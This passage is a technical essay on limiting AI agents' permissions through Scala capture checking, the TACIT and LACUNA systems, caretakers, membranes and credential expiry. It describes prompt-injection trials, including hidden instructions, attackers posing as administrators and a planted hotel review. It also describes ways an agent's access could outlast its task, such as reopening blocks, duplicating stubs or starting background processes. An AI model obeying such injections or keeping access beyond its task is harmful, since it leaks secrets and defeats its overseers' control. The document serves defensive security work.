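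A programmer first declares certain kinds of value, such as open files or network connections, to be capabilities. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* defines a capturing type as one of the form T^{c₁, ..., cₙ}, with separate notation for functions. T is an ordinary type, and the capture set in braces lists the capabilities that a value of this type may retain.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | a function from text to a number that retains no capabilities, called a pure function |
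| `String ->{f} Int` | a function that may use the capability `f` but no others |
| `String => Int` | a function that may use any capabilities |
| `File^` | a file that counts as a capability, short for `File^{any}` |

The compiler works out a function's capture set from its body. If the function writes to the file `f`, then `f` is in the set. For capabilities, Scala produces the kind of list that McCarthy and Wooldridge wanted Lisp programmers to write by hand. A function can use only the capabilities in its set, though it might not use all of them.

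Capture sets also account for indirect access. Suppose that `fs` is a capability for the file system and `l` is a logger that writes its messages through `fs`. The logger has type `Logger^{fs}`, and a function that calls the logger has `l` in its capture set. To compare such sets, Scala uses a relation written C₁ <: C₂, which means that C₂ accounts for every capability c in C₁. Leaving aside a rule for the parameters of classes, C₂ accounts for c in either of these cases:

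- c is a member of C₂.
- C₂ accounts for every capability in the capture set of c's own type.

The logger `l` has a type with the capture set {fs}, so {l} <: {fs}. Every capability derives from `any`, so {fs} <: {any}. A program can use a value with a smaller capture set where it needs one with a larger set, but not the reverse. The compiler therefore rejects a function that writes to a log where a pure function is required, even if it reaches the log through several layers of other objects.

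### Why a block cannot return what it borrowed

The program below, adapted from Scala's documentation, lends a file to a block of code:

```scala
def lendFile[T](block: File^ => T): T =
  val file = File("log.txt")
  val result = block(file)
  file.close()
  result

val later = lendFile { f => () => f.write("2.4.0") }
later()
```

`lendFile` opens a file, runs the block with it, closes the file and returns whatever the block returned. `T` is the result's type, which can differ between calls. The last two lines misuse `lendFile`. The block returns a function that writes to the file, and the program calls that function after the file has closed. Without capture checking, the program compiles and then crashes.

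With capture checking, the compiler rejects the definition of `later`, by this reasoning:

1. The block's parameter `f` has type `File^`, so it is a capability.
2. The inner function, `() => f.write("2.4.0")`, uses `f`. It takes no arguments and returns nothing useful, which Scala calls `Unit`, so its type is `() ->{f} Unit`.
3. The block returns this function, so T has to be a type that fits it. That type must have the form `() ->{s} Unit`, where s is a capture set that the compiler has yet to work out.
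4. T is also the type of `later`, which the program defines outside the block. A capture set can contain only capabilities that are visible where the set belongs, and `f` is visible only inside the block.
5. So s would have to include `f` to fit the function, and it can't.

When a name isn't visible, the compiler can sometimes substitute a broader one. If a function receives `fs`, builds a local logger from it and returns the logger, the caller can't refer to the logger's local name. The compiler gives the result the type `Logger^{fs}` instead, because `fs` is visible to the caller and covers everything the logger can do. In the file example, the compiler has no broader name to use, because `lendFile` creates the file itself and no capability visible to `later` covers it.

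Scala also prevents the function from escaping through the broadest name, `any`. It treats each occurrence of `any` as a different capability that belongs to a particular place in the program. A capability can flow to a place at the same level or a more deeply nested one, but not outward. Without this restriction, `later` could have the type `() ->{any} Unit`, and the function would escape.

Storing the function in an outside variable fails for the same reason, because the variable's type has a capture set too, and `f` isn't visible where the variable is declared. Putting the function in a list and returning the list also fails.

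The check can distinguish programs that look almost identical. Suppose a block goes through a list of numbers, writes each one to the file and returns their squares. With an ordinary list, all the writing happens before the block ends, and the compiler accepts the program. A lazy list computes each element only when some code uses it, so it must keep access to the file. The compiler adds `f` to the lazy list's capture set and rejects the program.

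### The release program with a borrowed permission

A Scala version of the release program could have a `lendRelease` function that requests a token, creates an object that can publish releases, lends the object to a block and cancels the token when the block ends. The compiler would reject a block that returned `publish` or stored it in a `tools` dictionary outside the block.

But the agent needs `publish` for several minutes, so the developer can run the whole agent loop inside the block, with a tool list that exists only there. The block ends when the model gives its final reply. The end of the block corresponds to 10:04, a time that no event marked in the Python program.

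This works only if the developer makes the block end when the task ends. If the loop waits inside the block for the user's next message, `publish` is still available at 10:30, and the compiler reports no error.

The credential also has to be part of a capability. An ordinary Scala string isn't a capability, so a function that captures the token as a string doesn't have it in its capture set, and the compiler will let the token escape. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* mentions access tokens as something worth tracking, but the programmer has to declare a special type for them. The object that `lendRelease` creates should keep the string private and never return it.

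### Agents that submit programs to a compiler

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies capture checking to AI agents. Its system, TACIT, is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. The model writes a short Scala program for each step and sends it to TACIT as the argument of a tool call. If the compiler finds an error, TACIT returns the error message and the model can try again. Otherwise TACIT runs the program. TACIT's library handles all access to files, the network and other programs.

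To read a file, the model's program has to request access to a directory:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val notes = access("/project/notes.md").read()
  println(notes)
}
```

Inside the braces, the program can open files under `/project`. TACIT checks the paths while the program runs, because a type such as `String` doesn't indicate which directory a path leads to. When the block returns, TACIT also invalidates the capability. Similar functions give temporary permission to contact named internet hosts or run named commands.

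Each file object captures the capability it came from, so a block can't return one. In one benchmark run, a model wrote a program whose block returned a list of file objects, and the compiler rejected it. This may well have been an ordinary programming mistake. If so, an agent's code can let a permission escape even when no attacker is involved.

TACIT can keep a session open across a conversation, so that variables from one turn are available in the next. In an example from Odersky and colleagues, the model summarises a contract in one turn and the user asks a follow-up question in the next. The summary is still available, but the permission to read files ended when the block that granted it returned. No variable can have kept the permission, because the compiler would have rejected a program that defined such a variable.

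However, the model can request access again. In TACIT's published interface, the program chooses the directory in its own request, and the general input/output permission that a request needs is available throughout the session. Unless a developer adds a further check, the model can open a new block for the same directory in the next turn, so the agent's access outlasts the old capability, as with Alexander's handles. A developer could fix this in TACIT's library, for example by making `requestFileSystem` prompt the user or check which task is active.

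#### Safe mode

The compiler's checks are reliable only if a program can't hide a capability from them, and ordinary Scala has several ways to hide one. A programmer can use a type cast to make the compiler treat a value as a different type, so a function that uses a file could pass for a pure one. Reflection lets a running program look up code by name and call it, which the compiler can't track.

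TACIT therefore compiles everything the model writes in safe mode, a restricted version of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions:

- no type casts or pattern matches that the compiler can't check
- no use of a library module for deliberately unsafe features
- no annotations that switch off checks
- no reflection
- capture checking always on, including for changes to data
- no use of global objects unless they are safe too

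Scala 3.8.3 introduced an experimental safe mode. In *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, Mazur says it is meant for code that is written by agents or otherwise untrusted.

Useful programs usually need some code that breaks these rules. A developer can write that code outside safe mode and label it `@assumeSafe`, which makes it available to the model's programs. Scala's documentation gives the example of an email function that shows the user each message and asks for confirmation before sending it. The compiler doesn't verify that the label is justified, so it won't report an error if the developer forgets the confirmation step or if a labelled function secretly saves the capabilities it receives.

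Safe mode also permits exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong and can carry information out of a block. Tracking them all in types would be impractical because so many ordinary operations, including division by zero, can cause one. TACIT catches exceptions at run time instead, and the compiler prevents them from containing capabilities.

### The scope as the agent's permissions

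In TACIT, the model's program is separate from the agent that sends it. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the request to the model inside an ordinary Scala program. When the running program reaches `agent[Int]("count the open bug reports")`, the model writes code that should produce a whole number. LACUNA compiles this code as if the developer had typed it at that point, and runs it only if it compiles.

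The model's code can use the variables, functions and tools whose names are visible where the `agent` call is made, so the lexical scope there is the agent's set of permissions. A developer can give an agent different permissions at different stages of its work by making the calls from different places. If a file capability is in scope but no network capability is, the model's code can read a bug report but can't send it anywhere. The model's code can also contain further `agent` calls, which normally have access to everything visible in the surrounding code. To give a subagent fewer permissions, the developer can put its call in a separate function, where the caller's local variables aren't visible.

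Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the escape rule with a function, `withIO`, that lends an input/output capability called `io` to a block of code. In one call, the developer asks the model to read a system file using `io`. The model's code returns the file's text, and the compiler accepts it because text retains no capabilities. In another call, the developer asks for a function that can read files later. The model writes one that takes a path and reads the file through `io`. Its type is `String ->{io} String`, and the compiler rejects it with the message "Capability io outlives its scope". The model wrote what the developer asked for, since the request itself was for an escaping closure.

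LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In another example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code subtracts correctly but returns text instead of a number. Python would change the balance before the error appeared. LACUNA runs none of the code, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

### What the attack trials measured

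TACIT also uses capture sets to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a directory marked as classified, it gets the contents in a wrapper and can process them only by passing the wrapper a pure function. A pure function holds no capabilities, so it can't print the secret, save it or send it anywhere. If the program prints the wrapper, the user sees the text but the model gets only asterisks. A trusted model on the user's side can summarise the contents, and the summary stays in a wrapper.

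Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project whose `secret` directory contained API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined each of 12 ordinary user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Some of the injections included ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 trials, a malicious user either asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority, for example by posing as an administrator in an emergency. They ran all 131 trials twice for each model, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

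| Model | Trials | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11, mostly when the user was malicious. The perfect scores with the wrapper are expected from its design, so they mainly show that these attacks exposed no fault in the compiler or the library. A determined attacker would look specifically for such faults. The wrapper didn't reduce the share of user tasks the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Sonnet's lower score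 without the wrapper may be an artifact of the set-up, since it often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The researchers also adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel. TACIT blocked all 963 attacks with the model gemini-2.5-pro and all but one with o4-mini-high. In that one case, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but also quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the name of the attacker's hotel appeared in the output. Odersky and colleagues argue that this isn't a hole in the type system, because their policy allows the agent to show public reviews to users. That seems right, since the attacker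 didn't get a booking.

In this version, most functions that read emails, messages and reviews return wrapped text. The main model therefore wouldn't have seen many of the attackers' instructions, which probably explains much of the result. This protection may also have made tasks harder to complete. CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, also blocked all but one of the attacks. With o4-mini-high, it completed more tasks than TACIT in all four areas, including 81% against 53% in office work. With gemini-2.5-pro, TACIT completed far more travel tasks, at 64% against 1%, and the two were closer in the other areas.

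LACUNA let slightly more attacks through on its own version of AgentDojo, where seven of 949 succeeded with gemini-2.5-pro and one of 949 with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a permission that its task requires. While an agent has `publish` to release version 2.4.0, a malicious bug report could still get it to release 2.4.1.

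These trials counted leaked secrets and successful attacks while the agent was still working on its assigned task, so none of them measured whether it kept access afterward. A direct test would be to lend the agent a permission, end the block, and then try to get the model to use the permission in a later turn. Santos-Grueiro's test of cancelled handles in PORTICO was closer to this.

Machine-checked proofs show that the type system underlying capture checking is sound, which is evidence that a borrowed permission ends with its block. Zhao and colleagues also ran roughly 400 test cases without a model, each combining some of a developer's code with a snippet that LACUNA should either run or reject. Every case gave the expected result, but they don't report how many involved an escaping capability.

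Here, a type rule is arguably better evidence than any number of trials with models, because it applies to every program, not only those a few models wrote. But the compiler has to implement the rule correctly. In the forum thread *The Syntax of Capture Checking?*, Guofeng reported running the documentation's example of an escaping closure and not getting the promised error. Another user replied that the checker at the time caught the escape only if the programmer added `sealed` to the type parameter. The current documentation shows the error without `sealed`. Odersky and colleagues note that nobody has yet given a full soundness argument for safe mode, on which TACIT depends.

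### Whether models can write code that passes

Few developers would accept a compiler check that made agents fail at their work. Both groups of researchers tested agents on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. Odersky and colleagues also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub. The table compares agents that made ordinary tool calls with agents that wrote checked Scala.

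| System | Model | Test | Ordinary tool calls | Checked Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
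| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| LACUNA | deepseek-v4-flash | τ²-bench, four areas | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| LACUNA | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | τ²-bench, four areas | 33.2% | 29.1% |

TACIT's agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary ones on τ²-bench. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the compiler's error messages and to tools that return data with named fields. On SWE-bench Lite, the TACIT agent solved five fewer of the 300 problems than the ordinary agent.

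The τ²-bench gains show that models can write typed Scala, but they are weaker evidence about borrowed permissions. The customer-service functions that Odersky and colleagues list, such as one for cancelling a reservation, take ordinary values like a reservation number, so the model can use them without opening a block. On SWE-bench Lite, the model had to request access to files and commands. The small loss there is therefore more relevant, although it comes from a single model.

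With the stronger model, *LACUNA*'s agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks and the ordinary agent solved 90.0%, although the paper's abstract describes the two as on par. The gap was wider in retail, at 58.8% against 80.9%. Each task ran only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. With the weaker model, *LACUNA*'s agent came closer to the ordinary agent and beat it in one of the four areas.

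The two systems also differed in how often the compiler rejected the models' code. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs that models sent to TACIT needed a retry, depending on the model and the area, and those programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to permissions. For example, models often forgot that a dollar sign has a special meaning inside some Scala strings.

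LACUNA's compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that deepseek-v4-flash wrote for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions. The model needed an average of 0.7 retries per question, and two-thirds of the questions needed none. In τ²-bench's retail conversations, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the same model's code. Zhao and colleagues explain that this code is harder to write because it has to combine tool results, earlier parts of the conversation and the shop's rules. For gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecom, where the agent made no progress on most turns. Because rejected code never runs, a model that writes poor Scala does little harm, though it also gets little done. The researchers chose small, cheap models, and stronger ones would probably have less code rejected.

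### What happens outside the compiler's view

When a program uses its permission to run a command such as `git`, it starts a separate process. The compiler cannot check what that process does, so the only protection left is the list of allowed commands. If an allowed command started a background process, that process could keep working after the block had ended, just as a separate worker can finish uploads after the Python program has stopped. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and running the whole system in a sandbox, an environment that limits what its processes can reach.

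LACUNA can run without safe mode, but the model's code can then use reflection and access other processes directly. Neither requires a capability, so both are ambient authority. Zhao and colleagues recommend always using safe mode, and treating the model's code as ordinary untrusted code when safe mode is off.

Secrets can also leak through timing. A pure function can't send a secret anywhere, but it could run longer if the secret begins with a particular letter, and anyone who measured the delay would learn something about the secret. TACIT doesn't try to prevent this. Neither system's type checking stops a program from running forever, so developers have to set limits on time and cost.

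Even if none can escape, an agent's permissions are only as narrow as the developer makes them. The compiler enforces the scope at each `agent` call but can't determine which capabilities in that scope the task needs.

### The cost of adoption

TACIT's reusable parts come to about 1,000 lines of Scala, and writing them requires someone who understands capture checking. Each new area of work also needs descriptions of its tools. These took a few hundred lines for the airline and retail tests, about as long as the descriptions they replace, and models can help write them. Checking a typical program takes less than a second, much less than the model takes to write it. LACUNA's overhead adds up faster, because each nested call needs at least one more model response and another compiler run.

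The larger drawback is probably the choice of language, since most agent frameworks use Python, which has no comparable check. According to Odersky and colleagues, Scala 3 is the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in types. Its capture checking is still experimental, although Scala's documentation expects it to become stable soon. They also considered older capability languages such as E, which enforce their rules only at run time. To get the same guarantees, E would need either capture tracking or closures that can't retain capabilities at all. In the second case, `publish` couldn't keep its token.

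The Scala Days talk *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* introduces an attempt at wider use, an agent called CapybaraClaw that is based on TACIT. EPFL, the Swiss university where Odersky works, is developing it with the software company VirtusLab. They intend it to run continuously instead of stopping after one task. If such an agent kept its whole loop inside a single block, the block would never end, so its developers will have to lend permissions for smaller pieces of work.

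## Revoking a permission that has already escaped

Python has no check like Scala's, and the agent needs `publish` in its tool list anyway. The release program can still make `publish` stop working at 10:04, although many security researchers doubted that a capability system could do this. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper in which Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that when capabilities are unforgeable references, "revocation is infeasible".

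Miller and colleagues agree that only the holder can remove a capability, but reply that Alice doesn't have to give Bob the capability itself. She can give him a forwarder, an object that passes his messages on to the resource, and keep a switch that turns it off. After she turns it off, Bob still holds the forwarder but can't reach the resource through it.

Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and Shapiro's paper answers objections by extending the capability model. That complaint seems weak here too, because a forwarder is an ordinary object, and they build one using only features that Dennis and Van Horn's original design already had.

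### Redell's caretaker

The classic account, Redell's doctoral thesis *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), calls the intermediary a caretaker. Redell also considered taking capabilities back directly. The owner could search the holder's memory and weaken every copy, but the holder might move copies during the search or have already passed some on. The system could forbid copying, but then the holder couldn't pass the capability to another program as a parameter. Changing the resource's internal identifier would disable every copy, including those of people who should keep their access.

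In Python, a caretaker for the release program takes ten lines:

```python
def make_caretaker(target):
    def forward(*args):
        if target is None:
            raise PermissionError("access has ended")
        return target(*args)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal target
        target = None
    return forward, revoke
tools["publish"], end_release = make_caretaker(start_task(request_token()))
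```

`start_task` is the original version, which returns a `publish` function that has captured the token. Line 10 passes that function to `make_caretaker` and gets back two functions, `forward` and `revoke`. `forward` goes into the dictionary under the name "publish", and the main program keeps `revoke` under the name `end_release`. In lines 2 and 5, `*args` stands for whatever arguments the caller supplies. `nonlocal` lets `revoke` change `make_caretaker`'s variable `target`.

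| Time | Event | Value of `target` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Line 10 runs | the original `publish` | the agent has a working tool |
| 10:03 | The agent calls "publish" with "2.4.0" | the original `publish` | `forward` calls it, and the release goes out |
| 10:04 | The main program calls `end_release()` | `None` | Python can discard the original function and its token |
| 10:30 | The agent calls "publish" with "2.4.1" | `None` | `forward` raises an error and sends nothing |

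At 10:30 the agent still holds the same closure as at 10:03, and only the value of its captured variable has changed. Miller and Shapiro describe this as a loss of authority without a loss of permission. The agent still has permission to call `forward`.

Python closures keep variables instead of copying their values, which lets `publish` keep its token and also lets the caretaker revoke it. `forward` and `revoke` share one variable, so when `revoke` clears it, it is empty for `forward` too. If `forward` had copied the value of `target` at 10:00, as in McCarthy and Wooldridge's proposal for Lisp, it would still have the original function at 10:30, and `revoke` would have no effect on it.

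Redell had two practical objections to caretakers. Every use of the resource needed an extra call, which could take much longer than reading memory directly. The holder also had to use the caretaker differently from the resource. Neither matters much for `publish`, since a function call takes far less time than a web request and `forward` accepts the same arguments as the function it calls.

### When a call returns another way in

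A caretaker controls only the calls that go through it. Suppose publishing takes two steps and the agent runs code that can store functions. The caretaker's target is now `prepare`, which uploads a draft and returns a second function, `go_live`, which makes the draft public. At 10:03 the agent's code calls `prepare("2.4.1")` and stores the returned `go_live` function. After 10:04 the code can't call `prepare`, but `go_live()` still works at 10:30 because it has its own captured token and no caretaker in front of it. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge in a footnote that the simple caretaker assumes the resource won't give its clients direct access to itself.

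The solution is a membrane, which wraps everything that crosses the boundary between two parts of a program. This small version handles only functions and their results:

```python
def make_membrane(target):
    active = True
    def wrap(value):
        if not callable(value):
            return value
        def forward(*args):
            if not active:
                raise PermissionError("access has ended")
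            return wrap(value(*args))
        return forward
    def revoke():
        nonlocal active
        active = False
    return wrap(target), revoke
```

`wrap` returns text and numbers unchanged, but replaces a function with a forwarder. When the agent's code calls the forwarder for `prepare`, line 9 wraps the result, so the code gets a forwarder for `go_live` too. If `go_live` returned a third function, the membrane would wrap that as well. All these forwarders share the variable `active`, so one call to `revoke` disables them all, and the main program doesn't need a list of what it has handed out.

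A reference can also escape through an argument. If the agent's code gives `prepare` a callback to run when the upload finishes, `prepare` might pass `go_live` to that callback. A full membrane therefore wraps in both directions. As Van Cutsem explains, it wraps the callback on its way in and can then wrap anything the callback receives.

If a wrapped object returns to its original side, the membrane removes the wrapper. This skips the security check, but Yang (2013) points out that only code on the object's own side can get the unwrapped version. The membrane should also use the same wrapper each time a given object crosses. Otherwise, a program that registered a callback and later tried to remove it would pass two different wrappers, and the removal would fail.

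According to Van Cutsem, revocation was the original reason for membranes in Miller's thesis. Firefox now uses them to separate scripts from different websites. Membranes are hard to implement correctly, and they can't isolate two pieces of code that share a global variable either can change. The patterns themselves still have strong support from *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017), which gives machine-checked specifications of caretakers and membranes for a language with closures, changeable variables and concurrency.

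Membranes don't wrap strings, a serious limitation when strings grant access. *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (Stefan and Mitchell, 2011) describes an attack on Tahoe-LAFS, a file storage system whose capabilities are strings. Its designers intended read-only access to a folder to give only read access to its contents. But a user with full access could save the folder's read-write capability in a file inside the folder, and anyone who could read that file could then change the folder.

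Language models have the same problem because they exchange text with their tools. The model would receive `go_live` as a handle such as "rel_7f3k9", which a membrane can't distinguish from a version number. The server can recognize the handle because it has to look it up. It could record which permission each handle came from and reject every handle from a permission once that permission ends.

### Whether the token is still in memory

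When the caretaker's `revoke` sets `target` to `None`, it removes what may be the last reference to the original `publish`. If so, Python can free the function and its token. The membrane above only changes a flag, so each of its forwarders still refers to the function behind it, and the token stays in memory as long as any code keeps a forwarder. To fix this, the membrane could keep its targets in one shared table and empty the table on revocation.

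A flag lets the program switch access back on. Redell suggested this as a possible extension, partly because giving people new capabilities after a temporary suspension is inconvenient. For an agent, a flag would suit a short pause while a person checks something. Clearing the reference seems better at the end of a task.

Clearing the caretaker's reference doesn't remove other copies of the token. The `post` function received the token in a header at 10:03 and might have saved it in a log.

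### A call that has already started

Revocation can also happen in the middle of a call. Stefan and Mitchell tested this with Murϕ, a program that tries every sequence of events possible in a small model. Their caretaker consisted of a forwarder and a separate object that stored whether access was on. It never failed in a program that did one thing at a time. When several things could happen at once, Murϕ found a failure, which would look like this in the release example:

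1. The agent calls the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks the separate object whether access is on, and gets the answer yes.
3. The main program turns access off and receives confirmation.
4. The forwarder acts on the old answer and publishes the release.

An earlier study by Toby Murray had found the same flaw but hadn't repaired it. Stefan and Mitchell put the check and the forwarding into one object, so that revocation couldn't happen between the two steps. Murϕ then explored 13,720,000 states without finding a failure. An attacker might still delay the revocation message by flooding the network, so Stefan and Mitchell suggest also putting the code that decides to revoke into the same object.

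The ten-line caretaker has its check and its call in one function, but it can't stop a call that has already begun. If `publish` is halfway through an upload at 10:04, it keeps its token until it finishes, even though `target` is now `None`. `revoke` could instead block new calls and wait for the current ones to end, so that no call would still be running when it returned. But if an upload got stuck, `revoke` might never return, so it would need a time limit or a way to cancel the upload.

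### Passing the forwarder to a sub-agent

Agents often delegate work to other agents. If the release agent passes its "publish" tool to a sub-agent in the same program, the sub-agent gets `forward`, because the release agent has nothing else to pass. `end_release()` therefore cuts off both agents. Miller and colleagues make the same point with an example in which Bob passes his forwarder to a third person, Ted, and Alice can cut off both without knowing that Ted exists.

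The program that runs the agent can also put another caretaker around the first:

```python
helper_publish, stop_helper = make_caretaker(tools["publish"])
```

Calling `stop_helper()` ends the sub-agent's access but not the agent's, while `end_release()` still ends both. Redell wanted everyone who passes on a capability to be able to revoke it in this way. In one of Redell's designs, each person who passes it on adds a link to a chain, and the last holder can do only what every link allows. If a program receives access to the same resource from two people, either can withdraw their own grant without affecting the other's.

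Redell found that users could accidentally build a circular chain, which the system would follow forever. Long chains would also be slow, and each link needed its own small piece of memory. Redell therefore proposed building revocation into the operating system's innermost layer, where a single operation would always create a valid chain.

Cutting off everyone downstream can interrupt work that should continue. In the mailing-list discussion *Question about a capability pattern*, Thierry (2022) considers an employee, Bob, who leaves an organisation. Thierry notes that if the organisation revokes everything Bob delegated, the workers who depended on him need to reacquire their access. If that is easy, an impostor whom Bob created could do the same. Thierry suggests that a service identify the genuine workers and move their capabilities out of Bob's membrane before anyone disables the membrane.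 A sub-agent that is still checking whether version 2.4.0 installs correctly would need similar treatment if its permission came through the release agent.

### Access that ends with a block or a call

Someone has to remember to call `end_release()`. Even if the programmer writes that line, an error during the upload could make the program skip it. Python's `with` statement solves this using a context manager, an object with one method that runs at the start of a block and another that runs at the end:

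```python
from contextlib import contextmanager

@contextmanager
def lend(target):
    forward, revoke = make_caretaker(target)
    try:
        yield forward
    finally:
        revoke()

with lend(start_task(request_token())) as publish:
    tools["publish"] = publish
    run_agent("Publish version 2.4.0")
```

`lend` creates a caretaker and passes its forwarder to the block at `yield`. When the block ends, Python runs the code under `finally`, whether the agent finished normally or an error interrupted it. The forwarder is still in the dictionary afterwards, but the caretaker has disabled it, so the escape is harmless. Scala's compiler, unlike Python, would reject this program because the function escapes from its block.

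Redell's thesis contains a similar mechanism for single calls. The caller marks which capabilities the system should revoke when the call returns. The system makes a revocable version of each, gives one copy to the called program and saves another on the stack, next to the return information. When the call ends, the system uses the saved copies to revoke them all. A dishonest `retry` helper that put `publish` in its own list would be left with a useless capability. Callers could save time by leaving capabilities unmarked when calling trusted parts of the system.

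#### Cap'n Web

Cap'n Web, a JavaScript library from Cloudflare, lets programs call each other's functions over a network. When one program passes a function to another, the recipient gets a stub that sends each call back to where the function was created. Cloudflare says the library supports capability-based security patterns, and the GitNation conference talk *No REST for Cap'n Web* (2026) presents it as a tool for sandboxing AI agents.

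In Cap'n Web, the caller keeps its own stub and the recipient gets a duplicate, which the library disposes of when the call returns. In the closely related system on Cloudflare's Workers platform, the recipient takes over the stub itself. According to Cloudflare's *Lifecycle*, the platform also disposes of stubs received as parameters when the call returns. In both systems, however, a recipient can keep a stub for longer by duplicating it with its `dup()` method.

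If `retry` were a remote service, it could therefore duplicate its stub for `publish` and keep using it after the call. Disposing of the original wouldn't revoke the duplicates, because each one stays valid until its holder disposes of it. The rule exists to free memory. A program can't detect by itself when another program has finished with an object, so it needs a signal. To take access away from a recipient that won't give it up, the caller would have to pass a caretaker's forwarder or close the connection.

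Automatic disposal is still useful when a non-malicious recipient fails to release a capability. In *capnp-rpc*, an OCaml library for a related protocol, programmers must write each handler to release the capabilities it receives. The documentation recommends doing this even for handlers that aren't expected to receive any, because a future client might send some.

#### Borrowed handles

WebAssembly's component model, a standard for combining separately compiled programs, is stricter about borrowing. A component can lend another a handle to a resource for one call. If the borrower hasn't given the handle up by the time the call returns, the runtime stops it with an error. The component model has no equivalent of `dup()` that would turn a borrowed handle into one the borrower owns. A handle is a number that refers to an entry in the component's own table, so sending the number to another component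 as data gives that component no access.

CHERI, a processor design with built-in capabilities, similarly lets a program mark a capability as local, which limits where other code can store it. But untrusted code could leave a copy on the stack and look for it there when the program next calls that code. *Efficient and Provable Local Capability Revocation* explains that this form of revocation works only if the program makes sure that no such copy remains before it calls the untrusted code again. Clearing large parts of the stack takes time. CheriBSD, an operating system for CHERI, uses local capabilities only to limit the effects of bugs.

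| Mechanism | When access ends | Can the recipient keep it longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | when someone calls `revoke` | no |
| Caretaker in a `with` block | when the block ends | no |
| Redell's revocable parameters | when the call returns | no |
| Stub parameters in Cap'n Web | when the call returns | yes, by calling `dup()` |
| WebAssembly borrowed handle | by the time the call returns | no |

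Ending access automatically is safer than using a switch when the permission belongs to one call or block. But an agent's task usually takes many calls, and the model chooses each one as it goes. If access ended after every call, the program would need a way to decide whether the task was still going on, and would have to grant access again before the next call. A `with` block around the whole agent loop avoids this but, like the Scala version, works only if the loop ends when the task does.

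### What the switch depends on

All of these methods work only if the agent never received the token, because `end_release()` doesn't stop the release service from accepting it. If the token is in the process environment and the agent can run shell commands, the agent can send its own request without using the caretaker. Code running in the same Python process could also look inside the closure before 10:04 and copy the token. It is therefore safer if `end_release()` also cancels the token with the service.

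Some part of the program also has to determine when the task is over. The main program could offer `end_release` to the model as a tool, though not as the only way to end access.

In MCP, the caretaker belongs in the server, which holds the token, but the host is more likely to be able to detect when the task ends. Their developers could define a message that means "this release is finished", which the host would send without involving the model. The server would then need a separate caretaker for each task, because a single caretaker for `publish` would cut off every user when the first one finished.

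## Expiry and revocation at the service that accepts the credential

Calling `end_release()` at 10:04 has no effect on the release service. The service runs its own check on whether to accept a token, and it is not notified when Python frees memory.

The leftover window is the time from the end of the task until the service stops accepting the credential. If the task ends at time T, the credential expires at E and a revocation takes effect at R, then

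leftover window = max(0, min(E, R) − T)

E is infinite if the credential never expires, and R is infinite if nobody revokes it. The window is zero if the service stops accepting the credential before the task ends. The table applies this to credentials issued at 10:00 for the release task, which ends at 10:04.

| Credential | The service accepts it until | Leftover window |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 11:00 | 56 minutes |
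| One-hour token, with a revocation that takes effect at 10:04 | 10:04 | none |
| Five-minute token | 10:05 | 1 minute |
| Two-minute token | 10:02 | none, but the upload at 10:03 fails |
| Static key with no expiry date | someone revokes it | no limit |

A static key is a credential that stays the same until someone replaces it. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* points out that administrators can often set such keys to expire after a fixed time or a period of inactivity. An inactivity limit is weaker, because an attacker can keep the key from expiring by using it regularly.

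### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The token in the release example is what OAuth calls an access token, which the client sends to the service with each request. The client sends its refresh token only to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and gets a new access token in return.

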